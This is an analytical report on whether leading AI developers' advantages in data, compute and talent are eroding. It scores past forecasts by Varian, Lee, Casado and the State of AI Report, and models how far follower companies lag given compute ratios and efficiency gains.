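# Predictions that leading AI companies would lose their advantages, and how they turned out

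## The predictions, and how to score them

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, called frontier models. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since the late 2010s, investors, engineers, economists and forecasters have predicted that the incumbents, meaning the companies at or near the frontier at the time, would lose their advantage. Others have predicted that it would last or grow. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions.

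Much of the argument concerns moats, investors' slang for advantages that rivals cannot copy cheaply or soon. AI companies are said to have three: data, computing power ("compute") and talent. Competition regulators in Europe and America use nearly the same list. The *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), which the European Commission issued with Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and two American agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, names specialised chips, large amounts of compute and data, and technical expertise as critical ingredients. The four agencies worried that a few companies could control these inputs and so steer how the technology develops.

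### What it takes to train a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights until it does its job well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process.

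Developers first gather and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with selected examples, human ratings, and problems whose answers a computer can check. This later stage, which includes fine-tuning, needs less compute but a lot of skilled labour. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

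Besides the final training run that produces a released model, AI companies spend compute on smaller trial runs, artificial training data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that under 10% of it went on the final runs of released models. The shares were about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

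Companies behind the frontier may be able to skip exploration, because they can read the leaders' papers, listen to rumours, train on the output of the leaders' models, or learn that something is possible. They should then be able to put more of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether it holds.

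Anthropic's spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

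Training a model produces a file of weights. The developer can keep this file private and sell access to the model through its own service or its partners', which makes the model closed, or publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which makes it open-weight. Bengio and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. They also distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, so people who download the weights get a finished model without the means to make the next one.

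Developers can also copy some of a closed model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

### Four meanings of "the advantage will erode"

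People who predict that an advantage will erode often leave open what they expect to see. At least four different outcomes fit the phrase.

| Meaning | What would happen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap capability | Something only the leaders' models could do becomes cheap and widely available | The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and how many organisations can reach it |
| Shorter lag | Followers reach the leaders' level sooner than they used to | The time between a leader's result and a follower's |
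| Displacement | Other companies take the leaders' places | Which companies have the most capable models |
| Spread of ownership | Data, chips or researchers end up in more hands | The share that the largest holders have |

Companies can stop being the only ones with a capability even as their share of the world's AI chips grows. Suppose three companies own 70% of the world's 100,000 AI chips, and only they can train a model that translates medical records reliably, which costs $100 million. Three years later, better methods and cheaper chips have cut the cost to $1 million, and hospitals and universities in forty countries train their own. The world now has a million AI chips, and the three companies own 80% of them.

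An investor who predicted that reliable translation would stop being anyone's private advantage was right, but a government official who took that to mean chips would be more widely spread was wrong, because the three companies' share of chips rose from 70% to 80%. We can't tell from the example whether the lag shrank or whether the leaders lost their places, because that depends on what the three companies and everyone else built with their new chips.

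Cheap capability is the easiest of the four to document. Benaich cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and includes the cost of running a model but not of training it.

Ownership is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* lists five AI developers as the leaders in compute in late 2025, with OpenAI planning to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Yet other organizations had much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Companies also don't always own the chips they use. MiniMax, for example, rents all its research compute from cloud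 companies, so predictions about chip use and chip ownership need different evidence.

### The scoring rule

Each prediction is listed with who made it, when, and the date by which it was to come true. It is scored first on whether the event happened as worded by that date, and then separately on each of the four meanings it touches. A forecaster may be right about cheap capability and wrong about ownership, in which case both verdicts stand.

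Each prediction is scored as right, wrong, partly right or too vague to score. "Partly right" means that it met one of its conditions and failed another, for instance by naming the right event but the wrong size, or the right trend but the wrong leading company. A prediction that came true after its deadline is scored as wrong, with the later date noted beside the verdict. A prediction with no deadline is judged by how things stood in December 2026, and its verdict is provisional.

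"Too vague to score" has to be applied carefully, because it would be easy to put awkward cases there. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) contrasts older forecasts that differ in precision. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against the statistics. A 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to prove wrong, because it doesn't define "reliable". "AI models will become a commodity" has the same defect unless the prediction specifies what price, or how many suppliers, would make it true. Muehlhauser allows one exception, which the rule adopts. A loosely worded prediction still gets a verdict if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same one.

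### A public scorecard

Few forecasters in AI publish their own misses, but Benaich does in the *State of AI Report*, which he produces each year with his investment firm, Air Street Capital. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. According to State of AI Report (2026), a prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and every verdict comes with a one-line reason.

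Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial results. With half credit, the 2018 to 2024 predictions about industry (adoption, products and how companies behave) scored 75%, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% each for investment and geopolitics. The last two categories have only four forecasts each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score by 25 percentage points.

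Whether 48% is good depends on how hard the questions were. Most of the predictions concern events that were unlikely in any given year, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so 48% shouldn't be compared with a coin flip. Benaich also didn't give probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he was nearly certain of a prediction or thought it unlikely.

Benaich also grades his own predictions, and he has invested in AI companies since 2013, several of which he names in his introduction to the 2026 edition. The report acknowledges the self-grading and tells readers to treat partial verdicts with suspicion. That is sound advice for the latest batch, in which five of the ten verdicts were partial.

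State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every verdict with its reason, so outsiders can check the scoring, and some of it looks generous. One 2021 forecast was that small image-recognition models would match a record score with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counted this as a hit, although the model it cited scored 89.53% against the record's 90.88% and used about a fifth of the parameters. Another forecast, that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election, was marked partially correct with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time." A forecast about AI companies buying chip firms became a hit after the 2024 edition widened "acquires" to "acquires or builds", although the original wording never changes, according to the method page.

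Counting all three as misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%, but the change would matter a good deal to anyone relying on a single verdict.

According to the report, its misses have mostly been about timing. In 2018 Benaich predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That didn't happen in time, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. An investor who acted on the forecast and waited might have done well, but a regulator who needed the answer by 2019 would have had the wrong one.

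### What a record like this can show

The predictions people remember are a poor sample of all those made. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few prescient forecasts, while sceptics list a few embarrassing ones. Predictions about AI companies' moats are also remembered selectively. A 2023 memo from inside Google, which argued that the company had no moat, is still famous, but many similar opinions from that spring have been forgotten.

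One remedy is to choose forecasters for a reason other than their accuracy. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction, and commissioned a study of the predictions in their non-fiction. The researchers scored hundreds of these for correctness and difficulty. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought this was respectable but conceded that there is no clear benchmark. The writer Dan Luu reviewed past predictions himself and judged futurists' record to be quite bad overall (*Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*). Careful graders can evidently disagree about what counts as a good record, which is a reason to publish each prediction's wording and the evidence along with the verdict.

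Forecasting accuracy also depends on the subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute. The compute finding is weaker because some of those questions concerned scientific supercomputers that do little AI work. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found a similar underestimate of AI progress across a separate set of questions. It was worst among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other topics. It isn't obvious which way this error would bias predictions about moats, since faster progress than expected helps followers reach last year's level but also helps the leaders advance.

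*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to superhuman AI, admits that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Any scorecard therefore leans towards claims with numbers in them and away from strategic claims that may matter more, and no scoring rule removes this bias. Evidence on cheap capability is likely to be plentiful because prices and benchmark scores are numerical. There is less evidence on displacement and the spread of ownership.

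Aschenbrenner's essay also included the opposite kind of prediction, that open-source AI would fade. This report applies the same tests to predictions that the incumbents would keep or extend their advantage, so that the two sides can be compared. If both sides are wrong about equally often, the most likely explanation is that AI is hard to forecast. A large difference would be better evidence that one side had misunderstood what protects the incumbents' advantage.

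## Why cheaper AI does not by itself close the gap with the leaders

Most predictions that the incumbents will lose their advantage rest on the same argument. Training a good model takes a lot of data and compute, but compute gets cheaper every year and better methods get more out of both. A company that couldn't afford to compete last year can therefore afford it this year, and the incumbents' early spending no longer keeps competitors out.

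Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, said in early 2026 that the company couldn't simply scale up its compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

Cheaper chips and better methods help rivals match last year's models, but the leaders can use them too. If a new technique halves the compute needed for any given result, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much, and it can use the compute it saves to build a better model.

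### Better use of data

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) ask whether the barriers that protect data-rich AI firms would weaken if systems learned more from the same amount of data. They model a system's performance as a function of the amount of training data, assuming that more data always improves performance but that, beyond some point, each further batch helps less than the one before. They ignore the cost of computation and, for most of the argument, assume that every firm has the same algorithms.

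Better data efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that firms need less data to reach a given level of performance, so more of them can reach it. The performance effect is that every firm, including the one with the most data, gets a better system from the data it already has.

Tucker and colleagues see several ways for large firms to gain more than small ones from cheaper AI, though they grant that the natural first guess is that it narrows the gap. It lets more firms reach each level of performance, and on a task with a maximum score, the leader eventually runs out of room to improve.

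One reason cheaper AI does not by itself close the gap is that a large firm usually has more to apply it to. If better recommendations raise user engagement by 5%, a company with a billion users earns far more from them than a company with a million. Firms that hold a lot of data also tend to have products and customers already, which is often why they invested in machine learning.

Some products have little value until they pass a threshold. A self-driving car that is almost safe enough, for example, has no mass market. If greater efficiency gets only one or two firms past that threshold, the market becomes more concentrated. And where customers all choose the best system, an improvement shared by every firm doesn't change the ranking, so the same firm keeps attracting them.

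Even a limit on how high scores can go may not help followers much. Raising a system's reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the average number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999. A leader near the limit can get more value from that gain of 0.9 percentage points than a follower gets from a much larger gain at lower reliability.

Tucker and colleagues conclude that the intuition that cheaper AI levels competition is only partly correct. Their model doesn't use data to measure any of these effects, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

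Their paper also distinguishes between two kinds of improvement that affect competition differently. Some improvements have the same effect as extra data, for instance when a developer trains a system on one large dataset before adapting it to another task. Others multiply the value of every example a firm has. Suppose a start-up has 10,000 labelled medical scans and an incumbent has 1 million. If a new method is worth 90,000 extra scans to each firm, the incumbent's advantage falls from 100 to 1 to about 11 to 1. If the method instead makes every scan as useful as ten, the advantage stays at 100 to 1.

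A free open-weight model, like the 90,000 extra scans, is worth a lot to a company starting from nothing but very little to one that already has something better.

### Three actors and "Capability X"

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applies the same reasoning to compute. Two trends together determine how much performance a given investment buys: chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for a given result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

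Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, has a moderate budget. A compute-limited actor might be an academic group or one person. Each actor's budget stays the same from year to year, all three have the same methods, and each can use only the models it trains itself. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

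Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones in the table are invented. Training a model with X costs $1 billion at the start, and the cost falls tenfold a year. The three actors spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million.

| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can train one | What the large investor's model would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
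| 1 | $100 million | The large investor | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The secondary actor as well | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | All three | $100 billion |

By year 3, everyone has X because of the access effect. But the performance effect means that the large investor is by then training models that would once have cost a hundred times as much as X.

Pilz and colleagues conclude, with some qualifications, that if it takes a very capable general model to automate cyberattacks or help design a biological weapon, the large investors will probably also be the first to train one that can. A developer that doesn't test its models rigorously may learn what they can do only after the public has them. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, so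 a dangerous biological tool might come from a much smaller developer.

Everyone else reaches the dangerous capability later, and society has until then to prepare its defences. Pilz and colleagues don't estimate this delay, but a small extension of their model gives a figure.

### How far behind a follower stays

Suppose that leader and follower know the same methods. The compute that each puts into its best model grows g-fold a year, and efficiency improves a-fold a year. Each company's models then improve as if its compute were growing by g × a a year with no change in methods. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, the follower matches today's leader once growth has made up a factor of R:

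lag in years = ln R / ln(g × a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined growth is twelvefold, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. At the same growth rates, a four-month lag means the leader has only 2.3 times the follower's compute.

Faster progress in methods shortens this lag but cannot eliminate it while the leader has more compute. If the rates of progress and the compute ratio stay constant, the follower's models improve every year but remain the same number of months behind.

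Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Efficiency is much harder to pin down. Published estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at about 3, though from the falling cost of running open models, not of training them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The figure of about 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a capability that already exists. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence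 Research Institute, a nonprofit.)

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the studies, including some of his own, in 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He thinks the evidence is poor, mainly because few developers publish how much compute they use. Small samples can also produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute, but a fivefold gain every month would come to 244 million-fold a year.

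| Compute growth a year (g) | Efficiency gain a year (a) | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute | Compute ratio that gives a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11 months | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 months | 3.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 months | 6.7 |

Even at the highest estimate of efficiency improvement, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is five months behind. Efficiency would have to improve 200-fold a year to cut that to four months.

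All of these figures hold only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, which requires more spending as well as cheaper chips. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from higher spending.

A follower with a flat budget can buy only 49% more compute each year as prices fall. If it starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and efficiency improves tenfold a year, it needs about 10 months to match what the leader has today. A year later, the leader has about 34 times the follower's compute, and matching what the leader has then would take 16 months. The follower falls further behind even though it benefits from every price drop and every new method.

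### When the lag is shorter than it should be

The formula is most useful when its results differ from the measurements. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If efficiency improves 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the formula implies that leaders with a four-month lead have 2.5 to 3.7 times as much compute as the followers.

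The actual ratio looks larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That includes the cost of serving customers, but Denain and Wu give figures for research compute alone. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Counting only the final training runs of released models, the ratios are about 15 and 18. The twelve-month periods don't quite match, and other companies also publish strong open-weight models, but all of these ratios are well above 3.7.

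If they are anywhere near right, something other than cheaper compute is carrying capability to the followers.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers why followers lag by less than a tenfold gap would imply. A gain that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the explanation must be something that helps followers more. Inventing better methods probably doesn't, since the leaders can run more experiments. Copying published or rumoured methods helps somewhat. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But leaders also learn from followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Distillation looks like the strongest candidate, and the essay's guess is that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. That would roughly account for the discrepancy, since a four-month lag implies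 a gap of roughly threefold.

The match is not conclusive, because a different measurement leaves little to explain. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a tenfold compute gap would produce almost exactly that lag. If it improves threefold a year, a seven-month lag implies a compute gap of about fivefold, and the lag still needs explaining.

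A high estimate of efficiency gains may also partly reflect copying. Researchers usually base these estimates on released models, and when a developer distils a small model from a large one, the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used for the large one.

### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that leader and follower know the same methods. Pilz and colleagues doubted this in 2023, pointing out that OpenAI had published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. If the leaders' secret methods are much better, followers should be further behind than their compute implies.

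Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They used regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into parts due to compute, methods shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, while improvements in shared methods were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

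Methods mattered much more at lower scores. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. So both the access effect and the performance effect appear in the same data.

Mertens and colleagues found large differences between developers, and some got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. But the advantage was clearest for Microsoft and Nvidia, and the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to rule out no advantage. The study relied on outside guesses about compute for the largest closed models, though its main result held without them. It also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it offers little evidence about what has happened since 2025.

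Even widely known methods may give the biggest spenders on compute the largest gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that better algorithms since 2012 had produced a total gain of about 3,360-fold at that scale, compared with less than 100-fold for small models.

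This also makes it harder to choose a figure for efficiency growth. Suppose developers keep using one good design and train larger models with it. Efficiency would then seem to rise by 63% a year relative to the old LSTM, but not at all relative to a recent transformer. A follower trying to match last year's leader needs savings relative to last year's methods. Without such savings, and with compute growing fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 17 months behind. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on very small models, none above 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are a long extrapolation, and the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

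Training time also adds to the lag. The formula gives a lag of zero when compute is equal, but a follower that learns of a new method on the day a model comes out still has to train its own model, which might take three months. Leaders can also delay releasing their best models, which makes the lag measured between public releases shorter than the real one.

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, for example, and on a task like that more spending soon brings no useful improvement. A leader may still keep its customers if its model is built into products they already use. Followers can also skip training by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, in which case the leader's compute makes no difference to how soon they get it.

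Finally, the formula counts only training compute. Reasoning models do better when they use more compute to answer, and a company can also run many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A follower that trains an equally good model may still be unable to run as many copies or run them for as long. The leader can use its extra copies for AI research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

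## Data: predictions that large private datasets would stop mattering

In the late 2010s, many people thought data was the big technology companies' best protection against competitors. According to Fortune (2021), the usual reasoning was that the giants trained better AI systems on huge datasets and up-and-coming firms couldn't keep up. A few economists and investors disagreed because they expected diminishing returns from extra data to give rivals a chance to catch up.

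### How more users could lead to a better product

Netflix can guess that someone will enjoy a show if most fans of their favourite film watched it. More viewers give Netflix more data, the data improves its recommendations, and better recommendations attract more viewers. *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) uses Netflix to explain this loop, which investors call a flywheel and lawyers and regulators call a data network effect.

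Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, objected to calling the advantage from data a network effect. In an ordinary network effect, such as the telephone's, every new user makes the service more useful to the others. Data improves a product only if the company hires people to analyse it and acts on what they find. Varian called this learning by doing, the way a factory's costs fall as it gains experience.

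Learning by doing can protect a leader even though each extra unit of experience is worth less than the one before. Varian's rule of thumb is that each doubling of output cuts unit costs by 10% to 25%. A company with ten times its rival's experience, or about 3.3 doublings, would have unit costs 30% to 62% lower. If data works in a similar way, it could also protect a leader despite diminishing returns, depending on how fast the returns diminish and whether a rival can get enough data elsewhere.

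Some data is easier to replace than other data. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who separate what a company learns about one user from what it learns across all of them. When people correct the suggestions of Grammarly, a writing tool, the company can improve its suggestions for everyone. A rival might be able to buy or collect a substitute for corrections from millions of users, but it can't easily get one customer's history.

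### What the forecasters expected

Varian was Google's chief economist when he presented his chapter in 2017. He showed that a program for recognising dog breeds became more accurate with more training images, but that the gains diminished. He also pointed to the ImageNet contest, where better algorithms, hardware and expertise reduced error rates for years although the number of training images stayed the same. He thought the main bottleneck was a shortage of skilled people, and universities were rapidly training more of them.

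The ImageNet evidence is weaker than it looks. All the contestants had the same images, so their results show that methods can improve without more data, but not how much a contestant would have gained from ten times as many images. Varian also had a stake in the answer, since his employer held a vast amount of user data and European regulators were already worried about companies that did.

Martin Casado and Peter Lauten, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, limited their argument to start-ups that sell to businesses. They argued that new data gets more expensive to collect as a dataset grows, while its value falls because it overlaps with what the company already has. Their main example was a customer-service chatbot. A company can quickly gather enough transcripts to answer "Where is my package?", but customers ask many other questions only once. In that example, the data's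 coverage levelled off at 40% of queries, and collecting more brought no advantage.

Casado and Lauten allowed for exceptions. Credit bureaus such as Equifax and Experian had dominated their markets for decades with data that others couldn't get. A cancer screen that was 85% accurate might attract far more use than one that was 80% accurate, which would bring in more data. But they had seen few such cases. Their firm invests in start-ups, which usually have less data than the companies they challenge, so the argument suited its business.

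Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, expected the opposite. A passage from his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, quoted on Goodreads, ranks the volume of data above computing power and technical talent. Lee and Varian both relied on diminishing returns. Varian thought that companies would soon have enough data but still need better people. Lee applied the idea to talent instead, expecting companies to need more data even after their people were good enough, which he thought would happen soon.

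Lee, whose venture capital firm invested almost exclusively in China, estimated the country's data advantage in a talk that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He said Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones, and three to four times as much data on each user because people in China paid, travelled and ordered food by phone. Together, these gave Chinese companies roughly a tenfold advantage in data. His forecast assumed that no new breakthrough would match deep learning, the neural-network method behind recent progress. Lee admitted that such a breakthrough might come, and that the United States would probably lead if it did.

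MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) disputed the idea that Chinese companies had more users. WeChat had 1.1 billion, nearly all Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. American data was also more accurate and more varied, though Chinese companies knew more about what each user did offline. The article added that user data might lose value, and chips and researchers might gain it, if other systems could generate their own training data as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had when it learned Go by playing against itself.

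The *Furman Report*, a 2019 review of digital competition for the British government, was closer to Lee's view of data. In a passage that Manne and Auer quote, it suggested that existing large companies might well gain most from AI because they had the data.

### How the predictions turned out

OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Meta had worked on chatbots for years and, as Manne and Auer point out, arguably had the world's largest collection of real conversations. ChatGPT still reached 100 million users in a couple of months. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard.

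OpenAI could do this because a language model learns by predicting the next word, so it can use ordinary text that nobody has labelled. Varian had listed labelled examples, such as photographs tagged "dog" or "car", among the requirements of deep learning. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) says that OpenAI trained GPT-3 entirely on public web data.

The amount of data still mattered. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lee was right that AI would need enormous amounts of data, but much of it turned out to be text that any company could collect. Most companies lacked the computing power to train on it.

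Google has since returned to the frontier. It has chips, money and researchers as well as user data, so we can't tell how much the data helped.

Reports of Lee's forecast about China give different timelines. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reported that he said China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. According to China Daily, his book predicted that China would have a slight lead in five years. In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Pressman and Chandler (2018) wrote that he expected China to lead within a decade.

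| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varian: extra data brings diminishing returns, and methods, hardware and skill matter more | None | Partly right. Private datasets didn't decide who led, but developers kept gaining from much more text |
| Casado and Lauten: data rarely protects business start-ups for long | None | Too vague to score, because "rarely" has no number |
| Lee: China could pass the US in business AI | 2020 | Too vague to score, because "could" allows either outcome |
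| Lee: China has a slight lead in AI | 2023 | Wrong |
| Lee: China overtakes the US | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Lee: the US probably leads if there is another breakthrough | None | Right, if large language models count as one |
| MacroPolo: self-generated data could make user data less important than chips and talent | None | Too vague to score, though chips did become more important |
| *Furman Report*: large companies may well gain most from AI because of their data | None | Partly right. Google is at the frontier, but OpenAI and Anthropic got there without its store of user data |

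Epoch AI found that Chinese models have on average trailed American ones since 2023, so Lee's prediction has clearly not held over that period. Nearly a decade after his book, The Wire China likewise concluded that the world Lee foresaw "has not yet come to pass".

Sceptics who doubted that private data would protect large companies from competitors were more accurate than their opponents, since two companies without a big consumer platform became leading AI developers. Google and Meta kept their private data, but their rivals succeeded without it.

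Chinese developers got much closer to the frontier, but it's hard to attribute this to their users' data. TechNode (2025) reported that in March 2025 Lee expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to dominate in China, with DeepSeek having the most momentum. Alibaba and ByteDance run huge shopping and video platforms, so their success is compatible with his theory.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and built its models without such a platform or a comparable supply of user data. Abbott and Marar attribute its low training costs to storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, changing the network's design and moving less data between chips. User data may still have helped Alibaba and ByteDance. Lee's start-up, 01.AI, announced in January 2025 that it would stop pre-training the largest models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones.

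### The data that companies now pay for

Developers have already used much of the public web. Abbott and Marar acknowledge this, and add that a growing share of what's online is AI output, which can make models worse if developers train on it carelessly. So companies look elsewhere for data, most of which costs money.

Some of the money goes on licences. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to use its posts. Abbott and Marar expect owners to sell to large and small developers alike, since an owner can sell copies of the same data to many companies. That makes exclusive control less likely, but small developers may still be unable to afford a licence. The Reddit fee alone would be over 40% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in about a year.

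Copyright claims can cost far more. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That September the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement equals about 15% of Anthropic's 2025 spending, as estimated by Epoch AI. It is also more than ten times MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute, so a small developer might not survive the same claim.

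But the settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training, so Anthropic gained no data that rivals can't get. The ruling may even help newcomers, because it found that buying and scanning books to train a model was lawful. At $20 a copy, 500,000 books would cost $10 million, plus scanning. Other courts could rule differently on whether this is lawful.

Developers also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade models' answers. They buy much of this work from contractors that serve several AI companies. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these contractors. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to leave as well. Meta's rivals could hire other contractors instead.

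Synthetic data, which a computer generates, depends less on outside suppliers. Abbott and Marar think it will make entering the market cheaper, though they accept that it can reproduce the faults of the real data it is based on. Developers also build training environments, such as simulated offices or software projects, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

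This kind of training also uses a lot of compute, because a model may need to attempt each task many times. That gives an advantage to companies with many chips, even if they have few users. This is close to the possibility MacroPolo raised in 2019, although public text reduced the importance of private user data before this kind of training did.

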